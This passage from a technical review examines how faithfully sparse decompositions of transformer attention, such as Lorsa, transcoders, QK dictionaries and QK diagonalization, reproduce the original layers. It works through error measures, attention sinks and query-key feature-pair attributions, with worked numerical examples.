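The best evidence from an actual decomposition is the test mentioned earlier, in which He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's query and key weights to the original ones. The full results list the freely trained versions separately by starting point.

| Query and key weights | FVU |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
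| Copied from the original layer, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original layer and fixed | 12.4% |

Letting the copied weights change reduced the error by about a tenth.

Sparsity is a likely reason. The 12 heads of a Pythia-160M layer have 64 value dimensions each, so 768 one-dimensional heads with the original query and key weights could reproduce the layer exactly if all of them could be active at once and take negative values. With only 64 heads active per token, the original routing no longer reproduces the output exactly, and training may alter the routing to compensate for the inactive heads.

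This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Lorsa misroutes. He and colleagues did not compare the attention patterns in this test, and different weights can produce similar patterns. Some departure from the original patterns may even be desirable. If an original head mixes several behaviours, a Lorsa head that isolates one of them should have a different pattern from the mixture. The two trained versions may also have found different routing despite their similar errors of 11.3% and 11.2%.

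### Similar loss, different attention

Whole models can also perform almost equally well with very different attention. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports losses for the sparse post-training of GPT-2 described earlier and for OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The method gives every pair of tokens a gate that either leaves the attention weight unchanged or sets it to zero. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a chosen target.

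| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

GPT-2 worked on texts of 64 tokens, so an average head kept fewer than ten links per text. On one copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original model's preference for the right answer, but only 9 in the sparse version. They also trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, and both gave correct answers. One spread its attention over all the tokens, while the other attended to the digits it had to add and then, if necessary, to the carry.

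These results show that the loss does not determine how a model routes information. They are weaker evidence about replacement layers, because training also changed the rest of the model, so later layers could adapt to the new routing. The percentages probably also overestimate the change. Once a gate can set a weight to zero without raising the others, a head with nothing to copy no longer needs an attention sink, so some of the lost links may never have carried information.

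Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, identify one cause of such differences. They trained small transformers normally, then again with 20 to 100 times the normal learning rate for queries and keys. They counted the texts in which a large share of the attention fell on words that people had marked as relevant.

| Task | Performance, normal | Performance, faster | Texts with focused attention, normal | Texts with focused attention, faster |
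|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.1 | 56.9 | 12.7% | 43.0% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 92.4 | 93.4 | 41.7% | 76.9% |
| Hate speech detection | 55.7 | 56.9 | 0.0% | 43.5% |

In a simplified model, only some tokens are informative and the others contribute nothing on average. The prediction then depends on the product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the share of attention on informative tokens and $\mu$ is how strongly the head writes their content to its output, so half the attention with twice the strength gives the same prediction. In simulations, the loss fell to zero whether queries and keys learned 100 times faster or 100 times slower than the output and value weights. Almost all the attention went to informative tokens in the first case, while it stayed nearly uniform in the second.

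How a model represents its weights has a similar effect. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found different patterns when they trained $W_{OV}$ as a single matrix instead of as the product of $W_O$ and $W_V$, because the two forms learn at different effective speeds. Lorsa's parameters differ from an ordinary attention layer's by much more than this, so training may produce a different balance between attention and value, even where Lorsa reads from the right tokens. However, the study compared separately trained models, not a layer with its replacement.

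### A memorised data point

All these cases put in doubt what Olah calls mechanistic faithfulness, which means that a replacement computes its output by the same mechanism as the original. The problem arose when researchers moved from autoencoders to transcoders, which carry out a layer's computation themselves and could do so by a different mechanism. The move from autoencoders to Lorsa is the same kind of step for attention.

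Olah demonstrates the problem in a toy model with no attention. The original layer replaces each number in its input by its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_i) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder with a sparsity penalty, trained on random inputs, learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this input and writes the whole answer:

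$$p \cdot \operatorname{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

The original layer does not treat $p$ specially, but the transcoder gains from doing so because it can handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three. Such features appear only if the data contain repetition and the training rewards sparsity, and the amount of memorisation depends on the product of these two factors.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature gives the right answer for $p$. If the first number drops to 0.9, the correct output starts with (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature on its own writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it changes three independent numbers together.

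Web text repeats passages such as software licences many times, and Lorsa limits the number of active heads. Lorsa could therefore use fewer active heads by learning one that detects the licence and writes what several original heads would have written together. The output would be accurate and the z pattern might look sensible, but it would describe a single attention operation that the original layer never performs.

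### Matching derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how outputs respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the table of these responses, with one entry for every pair of an output number and an input number. In the toy example, the part of the original layer's Jacobian for the first three numbers at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the memorising feature with $\lambda=1$, all nine entries are one. Jacobian matching adds the difference to the training loss. Computing the full tables would be too expensive, but random vectors $u$ with independent components of mean zero and variance one give the same quantity on average:

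$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_u\, \|J_{\text{layer}}\,u - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,u\|^2 .$$

With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might still reduce the penalty without becoming more faithful, by adding barely active features with large weights that change its derivatives with little loss of sparsity. Also, if the original layer packs many features into few neurons, its Jacobian contains small side effects of this packing that a good explanation should leave out. Olah presents the whole note as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

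The idea looks promising for attention, because an attention layer's derivatives contain information about its routing. Let $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ be the output of one head. Differentiating with respect to the vector of an earlier token $k$, and leaving rotary embeddings aside, gives

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_k} = A_{ik}\left[\, W_{OV} + (W_{OV}\,x_k - o_i)\,\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \right].$$

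The term with $W_{OV}$ alone is the effect of changing what is copied from token $k$. The rest is the effect of changing how much attention token $k$ gets. In the three-token example, the derivatives with respect to the values are the attention weights, so the two sets of derivatives, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are very different even though the outputs agree.

The formula also shows two cases in which the derivative carries little information about routing. Every term is multiplied by $A_{ik}$, so a token with almost no weight has almost no derivative, whatever the reason for the low weight. And if the head puts nearly all its weight on token $k$, then $o_i$ is nearly equal to $W_{OV}\,x_k$ and the routing term is close to zero. Small changes therefore reveal least about the QK circuit when attention is concentrated on one token, and testing it there would require larger changes to the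 queries or keys. Olah tried Jacobian matching only on the absolute-value layer, so its effect on attention decompositions remains to be tested.

### Steps that disappear

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* presents a toy model in which a replacement skips part of the computation. The original two-layer network takes inputs of 1 for true and −1 for false, and calculates whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true.

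The first layer compares $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$ using four neurons, such as $\operatorname{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, which equals 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false. The second layer's single neuron adds the four results and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both comparisons succeeded.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, yet it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show one step from the inputs to the answer, but the original network takes two steps and fails when the connection between its layers is cut.

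The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Once a feature is active, letting it also write to a later layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature in that layer adds more. The study also reports preliminary evidence that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

Current Lorsa modules can't take this particular shortcut, because each reads from and writes to a single layer. He et al. suggest that a cross-layer version might be feasible, and that version could take the same shortcut. Induction would be hard to collapse completely, because the induction head depends on information from an earlier attention layer. But a cross-layer head could memorise that "Potter" follows "Harry", which would work for famous names but fail for invented ones.

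### When a difference in routing matters

If two ways of routing give the same outputs, the difference between them is sometimes of no practical interest. For example, if two tokens both have a value of zero, it doesn't matter which of them a head uses as its attention sink.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers broader support for the objection. The researchers used an automated method to find the connections that five Pythia models need for copying repeated sequences. They repeated the search with more and less common tokens and obtained 75 circuits. These differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers conclude that a difference in structure is not enough to show that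 two circuits use different mechanisms.

That conclusion rests on testing each circuit under conditions other than the one in which the search found it. All 75 circuits also consist of connections that the original models already had. A replacement layer learns new weights, and low error on familiar text doesn't show that it would pass a similar test. In the three-token example, changing the third value from 1 to 5 raises the decomposition's error from 0 to 4. People often want an explanation so that they can predict what a model will do on unusual inputs, such as a new kind of document or a prompt written to mislead it. The regularities that kept two mechanisms in agreement may no longer hold on those inputs.

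Some mechanisms produce the same outputs on every possible input, as two correct sorting programs do, so varying the text cannot distinguish them. The difference still matters for altering the model. If a decomposition attributes a head's attention to the wrong key feature, deleting that feature from the original model may leave the attention unchanged.

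## Preservation of attention patterns

A layer's outputs do not fully determine its attention patterns, so it makes sense to compare the patterns directly. This comparison is informative only for decompositions that compute their own pattern. It checks where a head attends but not why, so a reconstructed pattern can be right even if the features behind its scores are wrong. Several measures are available, and some can miss most of what a head does.

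### Five measures

For a query at position $i$, let $s_{ij}$ and $A_{ij}$ be the original scores and attention weights, and $\tilde s_{ij}$ and $\tilde A_{ij}$ the rebuilt ones. Four of the measures are

$$\text{score error} = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} (\tilde s_{ij} - s_{ij})^2, \qquad \text{pattern error} = \sum_{j \le i} (\tilde A_{ij} - A_{ij})^2,$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(A_i \,\|\, \tilde A_i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \log \frac{A_{ij}}{\tilde A_{ij}}, \qquad \text{total variation} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \le i} |\tilde A_{ij} - A_{ij}|.$$

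The fifth, top-token agreement, is the share of queries for which both patterns put the most weight on the same token.

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the share of a head's attention that would have to move to other tokens to turn one pattern into the other. If the original values are kept, the head's output changes by at most the total variation times the largest distance between two value vectors. Closely matching patterns therefore guarantee closely matching outputs, though the three-token example showed that different patterns can also produce closely matching outputs.

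KL divergence depends on ratios between weights, so missing attention and added attention affect it differently. Suppose the original splits its attention equally between two tokens and the reconstruction gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The divergence is 2.76 nats. If the two patterns are swapped, it is 0.69 nats, although the total variation distance is the same in both cases.

Squared pattern error penalizes mistakes less in heads that spread their attention widely. If a head attends equally to 100 tokens and its reconstruction attends equally to only 50 of them, half of the attention is misplaced, but the squared error is only 0.01. A reconstruction that moves 10% of a head's attention from one token to another has a squared error of 0.02, twice as much.

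### Errors in the scores

Because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, adding a constant to all the scores for a query leaves the attention pattern unchanged. GPT-2, for instance, adds a learned constant vector to every key, which changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount. A decomposition that left this vector out could have a large score error even though the omission would not affect the attention pattern.

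Subtracting the average error for each query removes this problem, but score error still counts every token equally, including those that get almost no attention. The table starts from four tokens with scores 2, 1, 0 and −8.

| Change in the rebuilt scores | Score error | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 added to every score | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth token falls from −8 to −12 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
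| Second token rises from 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.22 |

Score error ranks the three changes in exactly the wrong order. The reason is easiest to see by writing the KL divergence in terms of the score errors $\delta_j = \tilde s_{ij} - s_{ij}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(A_i \,\|\, \tilde A_i) = \log \sum_j A_{ij}\, e^{\delta_j} - \sum_j A_{ij}\, \delta_j \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname{Var}_{A_i}(\delta).$$

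The approximation holds for small errors. $\operatorname{Var}_{A_i}$ is the variance of the errors across tokens, weighted by attention. An error that is the same for every token has zero variance, and an error on a token with almost no attention weight adds almost nothing to the variance.

Low scores can still matter in a long text. If 1,000 further tokens have scores of −8, they together receive about 3% of the attention. Raising all their scores by 4 would give them 62%, although raising a single token's score by the same amount would have a negligible effect.

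The other situation is a fallback rule, where a head attends to A if it is present and otherwise to B. In *HeadVis*, which introduces a tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a head could do this just by giving A a higher score, but they don't know how common such rules are. Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and ten other tokens score 0, and the reconstruction wrongly gives B a score of 0. The KL divergence is 0.05 nats when A is present and 1.61 nats when A is absent. The mistake would barely affect the result of a test on texts that nearly always contain A.

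This competition between tokens is also why explaining a score falls short of explaining a pattern. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that understanding why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others, and that they have no automatic way of finding the important inhibitory effects.

### The attention sink

Attention sinks create a more common difficulty. Suppose the original pattern is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the rebuilt one is (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). The first token is a sink with a value near zero, so the head's output depends almost entirely on the other two tokens, and the reconstruction swaps their weights. Dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one gives (0.8, 0.2) for the original and (0.2, 0.8) for the reconstruction.

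| Measure | With the sink | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.083 | 0.832 |
| Squared pattern error | 0.0072 | 0.72 |
| Most-attended token | Same | Different |

The reconstruction is worse than a pattern that weights the two tokens equally, although its figures look good with the sink included. That equal pattern, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), would have a total variation of 0.03 and a KL divergence of 0.019 nats. If the two tokens' value vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, the reconstruction's error in the head's output is slightly longer than the output itself.

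Score error does better here. If the sink's score is the same in both cases, the other two scores are each wrong by 1.39, and the sink's weight does not dilute these errors. Pattern measures therefore can't replace score error in every case.

Removing the sink completely would discard information too, because attending to it at the right moments is part of a head's behaviour. The KL divergence splits cleanly into two parts. If $a$ is the original weight on the sink, then

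$$D_{\text{KL}}(A_i \,\|\, \tilde A_i) = D_{\text{sink}} + (1-a)\, D_{\text{rest}}.$$

$D_{\text{sink}}$ compares how the two patterns divide attention between the sink and the other tokens, and $D_{\text{rest}}$ compares the rescaled patterns over those other tokens. In the example, the two terms are 0 and $0.1 \times 0.832 = 0.083$. Reporting $D_{\text{sink}}$ and $D_{\text{rest}}$ separately would show whether the head switches off when it should and whether it attends to the right tokens when it is on.

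If the sink leaves only 0.1% of the attention for other tokens, $D_{\text{rest}}$ mostly reflects noise after rescaling, so it makes sense to calculate it only for queries with a reasonable share of attention outside the sink. One should also check that the supposed sink has a small value vector, since a token that gets 90% of the attention may be the one that the head is copying.

### Choosing the texts

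As with model loss, an average over ordinary text can hide rare mistakes, including those about when a head attends. Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its patterns on sample texts and its feature attributions suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999. When the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

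Another head in the study attends to the item that doesn't belong in a group. It was tested on 185 constructed sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. Its behaviour on ordinary text was much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when attending from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this weight to 0.08.

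Controlled changes of this kind would also be a suitable test for decompositions. A reconstruction should match the original attention pattern and how that pattern changes when one word changes. A rebuilt head that had only learned to connect place names might agree with the original fairly often, but it would probably keep attending when the country changed to Zambia, whereas the original stops.

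### Paired dictionaries in GPT-2 Small

Wynroe and Sharkey developed the paired key and query dictionaries described earlier. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* cites their learned mask as an earlier way to find matching features. In 2024, they trained dictionaries for layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 features for queries and 2,400 for keys. Training reduced the KL divergence between the rebuilt and original attention patterns. Rotating all queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged, so the pattern alone can't determine the rotation. Smaller loss terms therefore also compared the rebuilt query and key vectors with the originals.

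Each dictionary had 14 to 20 active features per token. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the roughly 69 million possible feature pairs, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. The rebuilt attention patterns looked very accurate, including those of two heads known to attend to names, but had small discrepancies where attention was more diffuse.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Wynroe and Sharkey substituted the rebuilt patterns for the original ones while the model ran. Ablating the patterns or replacing them with noise reduced the model's performance, and using the rebuilt patterns avoided almost all of that loss. This is encouraging, but ablating the patterns did little harm compared with ablating other components, so there was not much performance to recover. Substitution also uses the original values, so unlike a direct comparison of patterns, it can't detect attention moving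 between tokens with similar values.

In a brief side experiment, the two researchers trained dictionaries to reconstruct the query and key vectors instead. These dictionaries needed about 16,000 features to rebuild the attention patterns comparably well, nearly seven times as many as in the main experiment. The researchers did not tune this version carefully, so the exact ratio means little, but the result supports their view that much of the variation in queries and keys has no effect on attention.

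The removal of 99.9% of pairs overstates how sparsely live features interact, because 80–95% of the features in both dictionaries were dead. If 90% were dead on each side, only 1% of the possible pairs, or about 690,000, would join two live features, and the surviving pairs would be 4–7% of those. That is still sparse, but most of the reduction would come from dead features rather than from the mask removing pairs of live ones.

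### QK diagonalization

Jermyn and colleagues had more trouble matching patterns with QK diagonalization in 2025. Their method works as follows.

1. One encoder turns a head's query vector into query features, and another turns its key vector into key features.
2. Each query feature and its one key-side partner produce a table of scores for all pairs of tokens.
3. The method adds up these tables and applies the softmax to obtain a rebuilt pattern.
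4. Training reduces the squared error between the rebuilt and original patterns, with penalties that keep few features active.

In the rank-1 version, each query feature and each key feature is a single number. The team struggled to reach a normalised squared error of about 0.25 with an L0 well below $d_{\text{head}}$. This limit on L0 is essential because the dot product $q \cdot k$ is already a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ products, one for each coordinate, so using the coordinates as features would reproduce the pattern perfectly without explaining anything.

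About 1,000 features, all related to induction, accounted for nearly all of the net attention scores, however many features the method had available. Many were easy to interpret, such as a group that handled induction on surnames and another that handled induction on syllables within words starting with C or K. Training on one head at a time left the other features dead or almost never active. When all the heads in a layer were trained together, the other features tended to cancel out, with half adding positive scores and half negative ones.

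The choice of measure may account for part of this result. The squared attention weights sum to 1 for a head that puts all its attention on one token, but only to 0.01 for a head that spreads it equally over 100 tokens. Squared error therefore gives little reward for modelling diffuse attention, while induction heads often have sharp patterns. But this doesn't explain why training would keep features active if they cancel out. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the architecture and that a reasonable number of rank-1 features may be unable to model attention patterns. They moved on to higher-rank features.

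In the paired dictionaries, by contrast, one query feature can interact with many key features. Roughly 2,000 to 4,000 pairs survive per head, and a strictly one-to-one design might need a separate feature for many of them. The two studies used different models and error measures, which limits the comparison.

### Later results

Work from 2026 somewhat supports the suspicion about rank-1 features but does not prove it. Luger and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how to decompose an attention layer into sparse features as faithfully as transcoders decompose an MLP, and they doubt that sums of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head well. Most units might need a rank between 2 and 6, which people could probably still interpret, or some might need nearly the full rank of a head.

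*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful reconstruction, which approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. In GPT-2 Small, the relative squared error for the combined query, key and value weights was below 4% in every layer. This doesn't guarantee an accurate attention pattern, because a squared error of 4% means the norm of the error is 20% of the norm of the weights, and the figure combines the queries and keys, which determine the pattern, with the values, which don't. The team therefore checked the pattern directly before interpreting it.

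For one head in layer 9, on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", the mean KL divergence between the original and rebuilt attention patterns was 0.0405 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, so on average at most about 14% of this head's attention was on the wrong tokens. Removing a single unit from the rebuilt queries changed the pattern by 2.496 nats, about 60 times as much, and changed one attention weight by 0.775. The reconstruction error was therefore small compared with the effect the team wanted to study.

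The team checked one head on one short prompt, which it picked because this gave the clearest response among 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and feature pair. The average also includes the first token, whose pattern is always correct because it can only attend to itself. If a sink is present, 0.0405 nats could understate the mismatch on the other tokens. For example, if both patterns put 90% of their attention on a sink, this figure would correspond to about 0.4 nats over the remaining tokens.

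### Thousands of heads against a dozen

Yan and colleagues could compare patterns head by head because their factors rebuild the weights of the original heads. The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues also allows this comparison. Its parts span several heads, but they add up to weight matrices in which each head keeps its original position. Bushnaq and colleagues aim to preserve the network's outputs even when an adversary chooses which of the supposedly unnecessary parts to remove. The same adversarial search could be used to find the removals that change the attention patterns most, which would test routing much more strictly than an average.

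Lorsa's attention patterns have no such correspondence with the original heads. In Pythia-160M, the thousands of Lorsa heads in a layer share 96 patterns, while the original layer has 12. One could pair each original head with the closest Lorsa pattern, but with 96 candidates, some good matches will arise by chance. Attention sinks make this more likely, because two heads that each put 90% of their attention on the first token have a total variation distance of at most 0.1, even if the rest of their attention doesn't overlap. Pairing also leaves most of the Lorsa patterns unchecked, and it assumes that one head's behaviour should correspond to one pattern, which attention superposition contradicts.

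He and colleagues connect the two sets of heads through their outputs. At each token, Lorsa head $n$ writes a vector $b_n = z^n u_n$. They express the output $o_h$ of each original head as a combination of these vectors,

$$o_h \approx \sum_n c_{n,h}\, b_n,$$

where $c_{n,h}$ is the contribution of original head $h$ to Lorsa head $n$. This is an oblique projection, which means that it allows for Lorsa directions that aren't at right angles. Because the original outputs and the Lorsa outputs have nearly the same total, the contributions to each Lorsa head sum to approximately one. The 90% counts described earlier rest on these contributions, averaged over more than a million tokens.

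A small example shows how to read these numbers. Suppose two original heads write (2, 1) and (0, 1), and two Lorsa heads write (1, 0) and (1, 2), so both pairs sum to (2, 2). Solving the equations gives these contributions:

| | Original head A | Original head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorsa head 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Lorsa head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Lorsa head 1 reaches the 90% threshold with original head A alone, so a simple count would assign it to one head. But head B also contributes, with a negative sign, so counts based on positive contributions could understate how many heads a unit involves.

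This may affect the estimate of attention superposition, which already differs between the paper's main text and appendix. The main text's 25% matches the appendix's share of units that involve three or more heads, so it may be based on that narrower definition.

The projection compares the heads' outputs but not their attention patterns, so a Lorsa head can have a contribution of 1 from an original head and still attend to different tokens. The contributions could be used to build a reference pattern $\sum_h c_{n,h} A_{ij}^h$ for each Lorsa head, which could then be compared with the pattern it computes. However, negative contributions could make some reference weights negative, which would leave KL divergence undefined. A mismatch would not necessarily be an error either, since a Lorsa head may correctly isolate one behaviour from a mixture.

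He et al. calculate KL divergences between attention patterns, but both patterns come from Lorsa. They remove a feature from the input of a Lorsa head and measure how much the head's pattern changes, keeping the largest change over a million tokens. The same code could compare Lorsa patterns with reference patterns from the original layer.

### Contributions from each source token

The matching problem disappears if one adds up all the heads first and asks how much the whole layer receives from each source token. For the original layer and for Lorsa, this contribution is

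$$C_{ij} = \sum_h A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j, \qquad \tilde C_{ij} = \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{top } K} \tilde A_{ij}^{\,g(n)}\,(w_n \cdot x_j)\, u_n,$$

where $g(n)$ is the group that supplies the pattern of Lorsa head $n$. Both are vectors in the residual stream, so one can subtract them however many heads each layer has. A relative error for the query at position $i$ is

$$\text{contribution error} = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \|\tilde C_{ij} - C_{ij}\|^2}{\sum_{j \le i} \|C_{ij}\|^2}.$$

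The layer's output is the sum of the contributions from all source tokens. If every contribution is right, the output must be right, but errors from different tokens can cancel. In the three-token example, both patterns give an output of 1, with contributions of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the output error is zero but the contribution error is 200%.

The measure also handles sinks without special treatment, since a token with a value near zero contributes almost nothing, however much attention it gets. In the sink example, if the other two tokens have values of equal length, the contribution error is 106%, while the total variation was only 0.06. If a head adds a constant vector to all its values, that constant reaches the output unchanged whatever the pattern is, because the weights sum to one. The constant should be left out of the contributions, or the sink will seem to contribute a large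 share of it.

Several works already calculate quantities of this kind, but none uses the layer's total contributions to test a decomposition. Lorsa's z pattern and the direct feature attribution of Kissane and colleagues split a single unit's activation by source token. Neuronpedia displays z patterns for the Lorsa heads of Qwen3-1.7B, but these describe the replacement and are not compared with the original model. Kamath and colleagues multiply each head's attention weight by the effect of its OV circuit to find which heads carry information between two features. Luger and colleagues use the length of one head's contribution to choose token pairs to inspect.

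Like z patterns, the measure contains only the product of attention weight and value, so it cannot separate the two factors. In the earlier "Potter" example, heads A and C both received a contribution of 1 from "Potter", with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. But raising the score of "Potter" by 1 increases its contribution to 1.46 in head A and to 2.32 in head C.

For a single head, later queries limit this trade, because a token's value is the same for every query that attends to it and each query's weights must sum to one. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so its contribution at that position gives its value. Its contribution to the second token then gives the weight the second token places on it, and the remaining weight is what the second token places on itself. Repeating this for each later token recovers the whole pattern, provided that no token has a value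 of zero. The method fails for a sink, which can receive any amount of attention without contributing anything.

A whole layer's output constrains the attention patterns less than a single head's output does, because only the sum over heads is visible. Two heads can exchange attention between tokens without changing any total, and one head's contribution can cancel another's. Heads in attention layers write to overlapping subspaces, so separating the layer's contributions by output direction does not reliably tell the heads apart.

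## Attributing attention scores to query-key feature pairs

Researchers split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from the query token and one from the key token. They use these contributions to check why a head attends where it does, which comparing attention patterns does not show.

### Expanding the score

In the expansion that Kamath and colleagues use, a sparse autoencoder writes the residual-stream vector of token $i$ as a constant $c$, a sum of feature directions $\phi_a$ and an error $\varepsilon_i$:

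$$x_i = c + \sum_a f_a(x_i)\,\phi_a + \varepsilon_i .$$

Substituting this for both tokens in the score formula and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\,G_{ab}\,f_b(x_j) \;+\; \sum_b g_b\, f_b(x_j) \;+\; h_i \;+\; E_{ij},$$

$$G_{ab} = \frac{\phi_a^\top W_{QK}\,\phi_b}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad g_b = \frac{c^\top W_{QK}\,\phi_b}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Each term in the first sum is the strength $G_{ab}$ of a query-key feature pair, scaled by the activations of the two features. The second sum contains key features that attract or repel attention regardless of the query token. The term $h_i$ pairs the query's features and constant with the constant on the key side. It is the same for every key token, so it has no effect on the attention pattern. $E_{ij}$ collects every term with an error on either side.

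The second sum is easy to underestimate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the heads that pick the option tend by default to attend to correct answers because of the constant on the query side. Query features that indicate a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency. GPT-2 adds a learned bias to every query vector, which has the same kind of effect. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the model's attention sink to this bias, the first MLP's transformation of position information, and the structure of the key weights. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. A search restricted to feature pairs would therefore miss part of what causes the sink.

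The expansion can reveal matches that are not apparent from the tokens. Luger and colleagues studied a head that, in a poem, performs induction on rhymes by attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair joins a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

One attention score can also have several independent causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the format and omits the column for the key-side constant.

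| Query side | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle | Key: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The entries add up to 5.0. The two large ones are on the diagonal, and the cross terms between them are almost zero. If the head were matching one combined feature with another, the cross terms would also be large, so their small size indicates two separate matches.

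### The share that feature pairs carry

An obvious fidelity measure is the share of the score that comes from feature pairs. In the table, this is 3.6 out of 5.0, or 72%. The constant on the query side contributes 12% through the key features, and the terms with errors contribute 16%. The denominator should leave out $h_i$ because it doesn't affect the head's attention. Including an $h_i$ of 5 would halve the share to 36%.

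Errors in the query and key compound. If the autoencoder captures 90% of what matters for the score in each, only about 81% of the score is free of error terms.

Cancellation is a bigger problem for this measure. Suppose two feature pairs contribute 12 and −8, and two error terms contribute 6 and −6. The score is 4 and the feature pairs also sum to 4, so their share is 100%, even though each error term is larger in magnitude than the score. With different numbers, the share could exceed 100% or be negative.

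Taking absolute values avoids this and gives the feature pairs 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. But a decomposition can inflate the absolute share by adding pairs that cancel. Two more pairs contributing 10 and −10 would raise the share to 77% without explaining anything. This is a realistic concern because half of the extra features in the QK diagonalization experiments added positive scores and half added negative ones.

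A better test is to drop the error terms at every key token, apply the softmax to what remains, and compare the result with the original pattern. Errors may cancel at one token but not at another, and this comparison would detect those that don't cancel. It would also ignore errors that are the same for every token, which don't change the pattern.

### Normalisation and position

Most models rescale the residual stream before it reaches the query and key weights, and the scale depends on the whole vector. Kamath and colleagues handle this by replacing the normalisation with a linear approximation at the given token and applying it to each feature direction. The terms still add up to the score, but a term is no longer the amount by which the score would fall if the feature were absent, because removing one feature rescales all the others. For example, if a token's vector has two components,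 3 and 4, and the model divides it by its length of 5, the second component becomes 0.8. Without the first component, the length would be 4 and the second component would become 1, a rise of 25%.

Rotary position embeddings make the strength of a pair depend on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens:

$$G_{ab}(\tau) = \frac{(W_Q\phi_a)^\top R_\tau\, (W_K\phi_b)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

If the query and key parts lie in the same direction of a plane that rotates by one radian per token, the strength is proportional to $\cos\tau$. The pair then raises the score when the features are on the same token and lowers it by almost as much when they are three tokens apart. A table with one number per pair is therefore incomplete for such models. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored position in their induction example, although it probably matters. For instance, if a text mentions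 several aunts, the head should attend to the most recent title.

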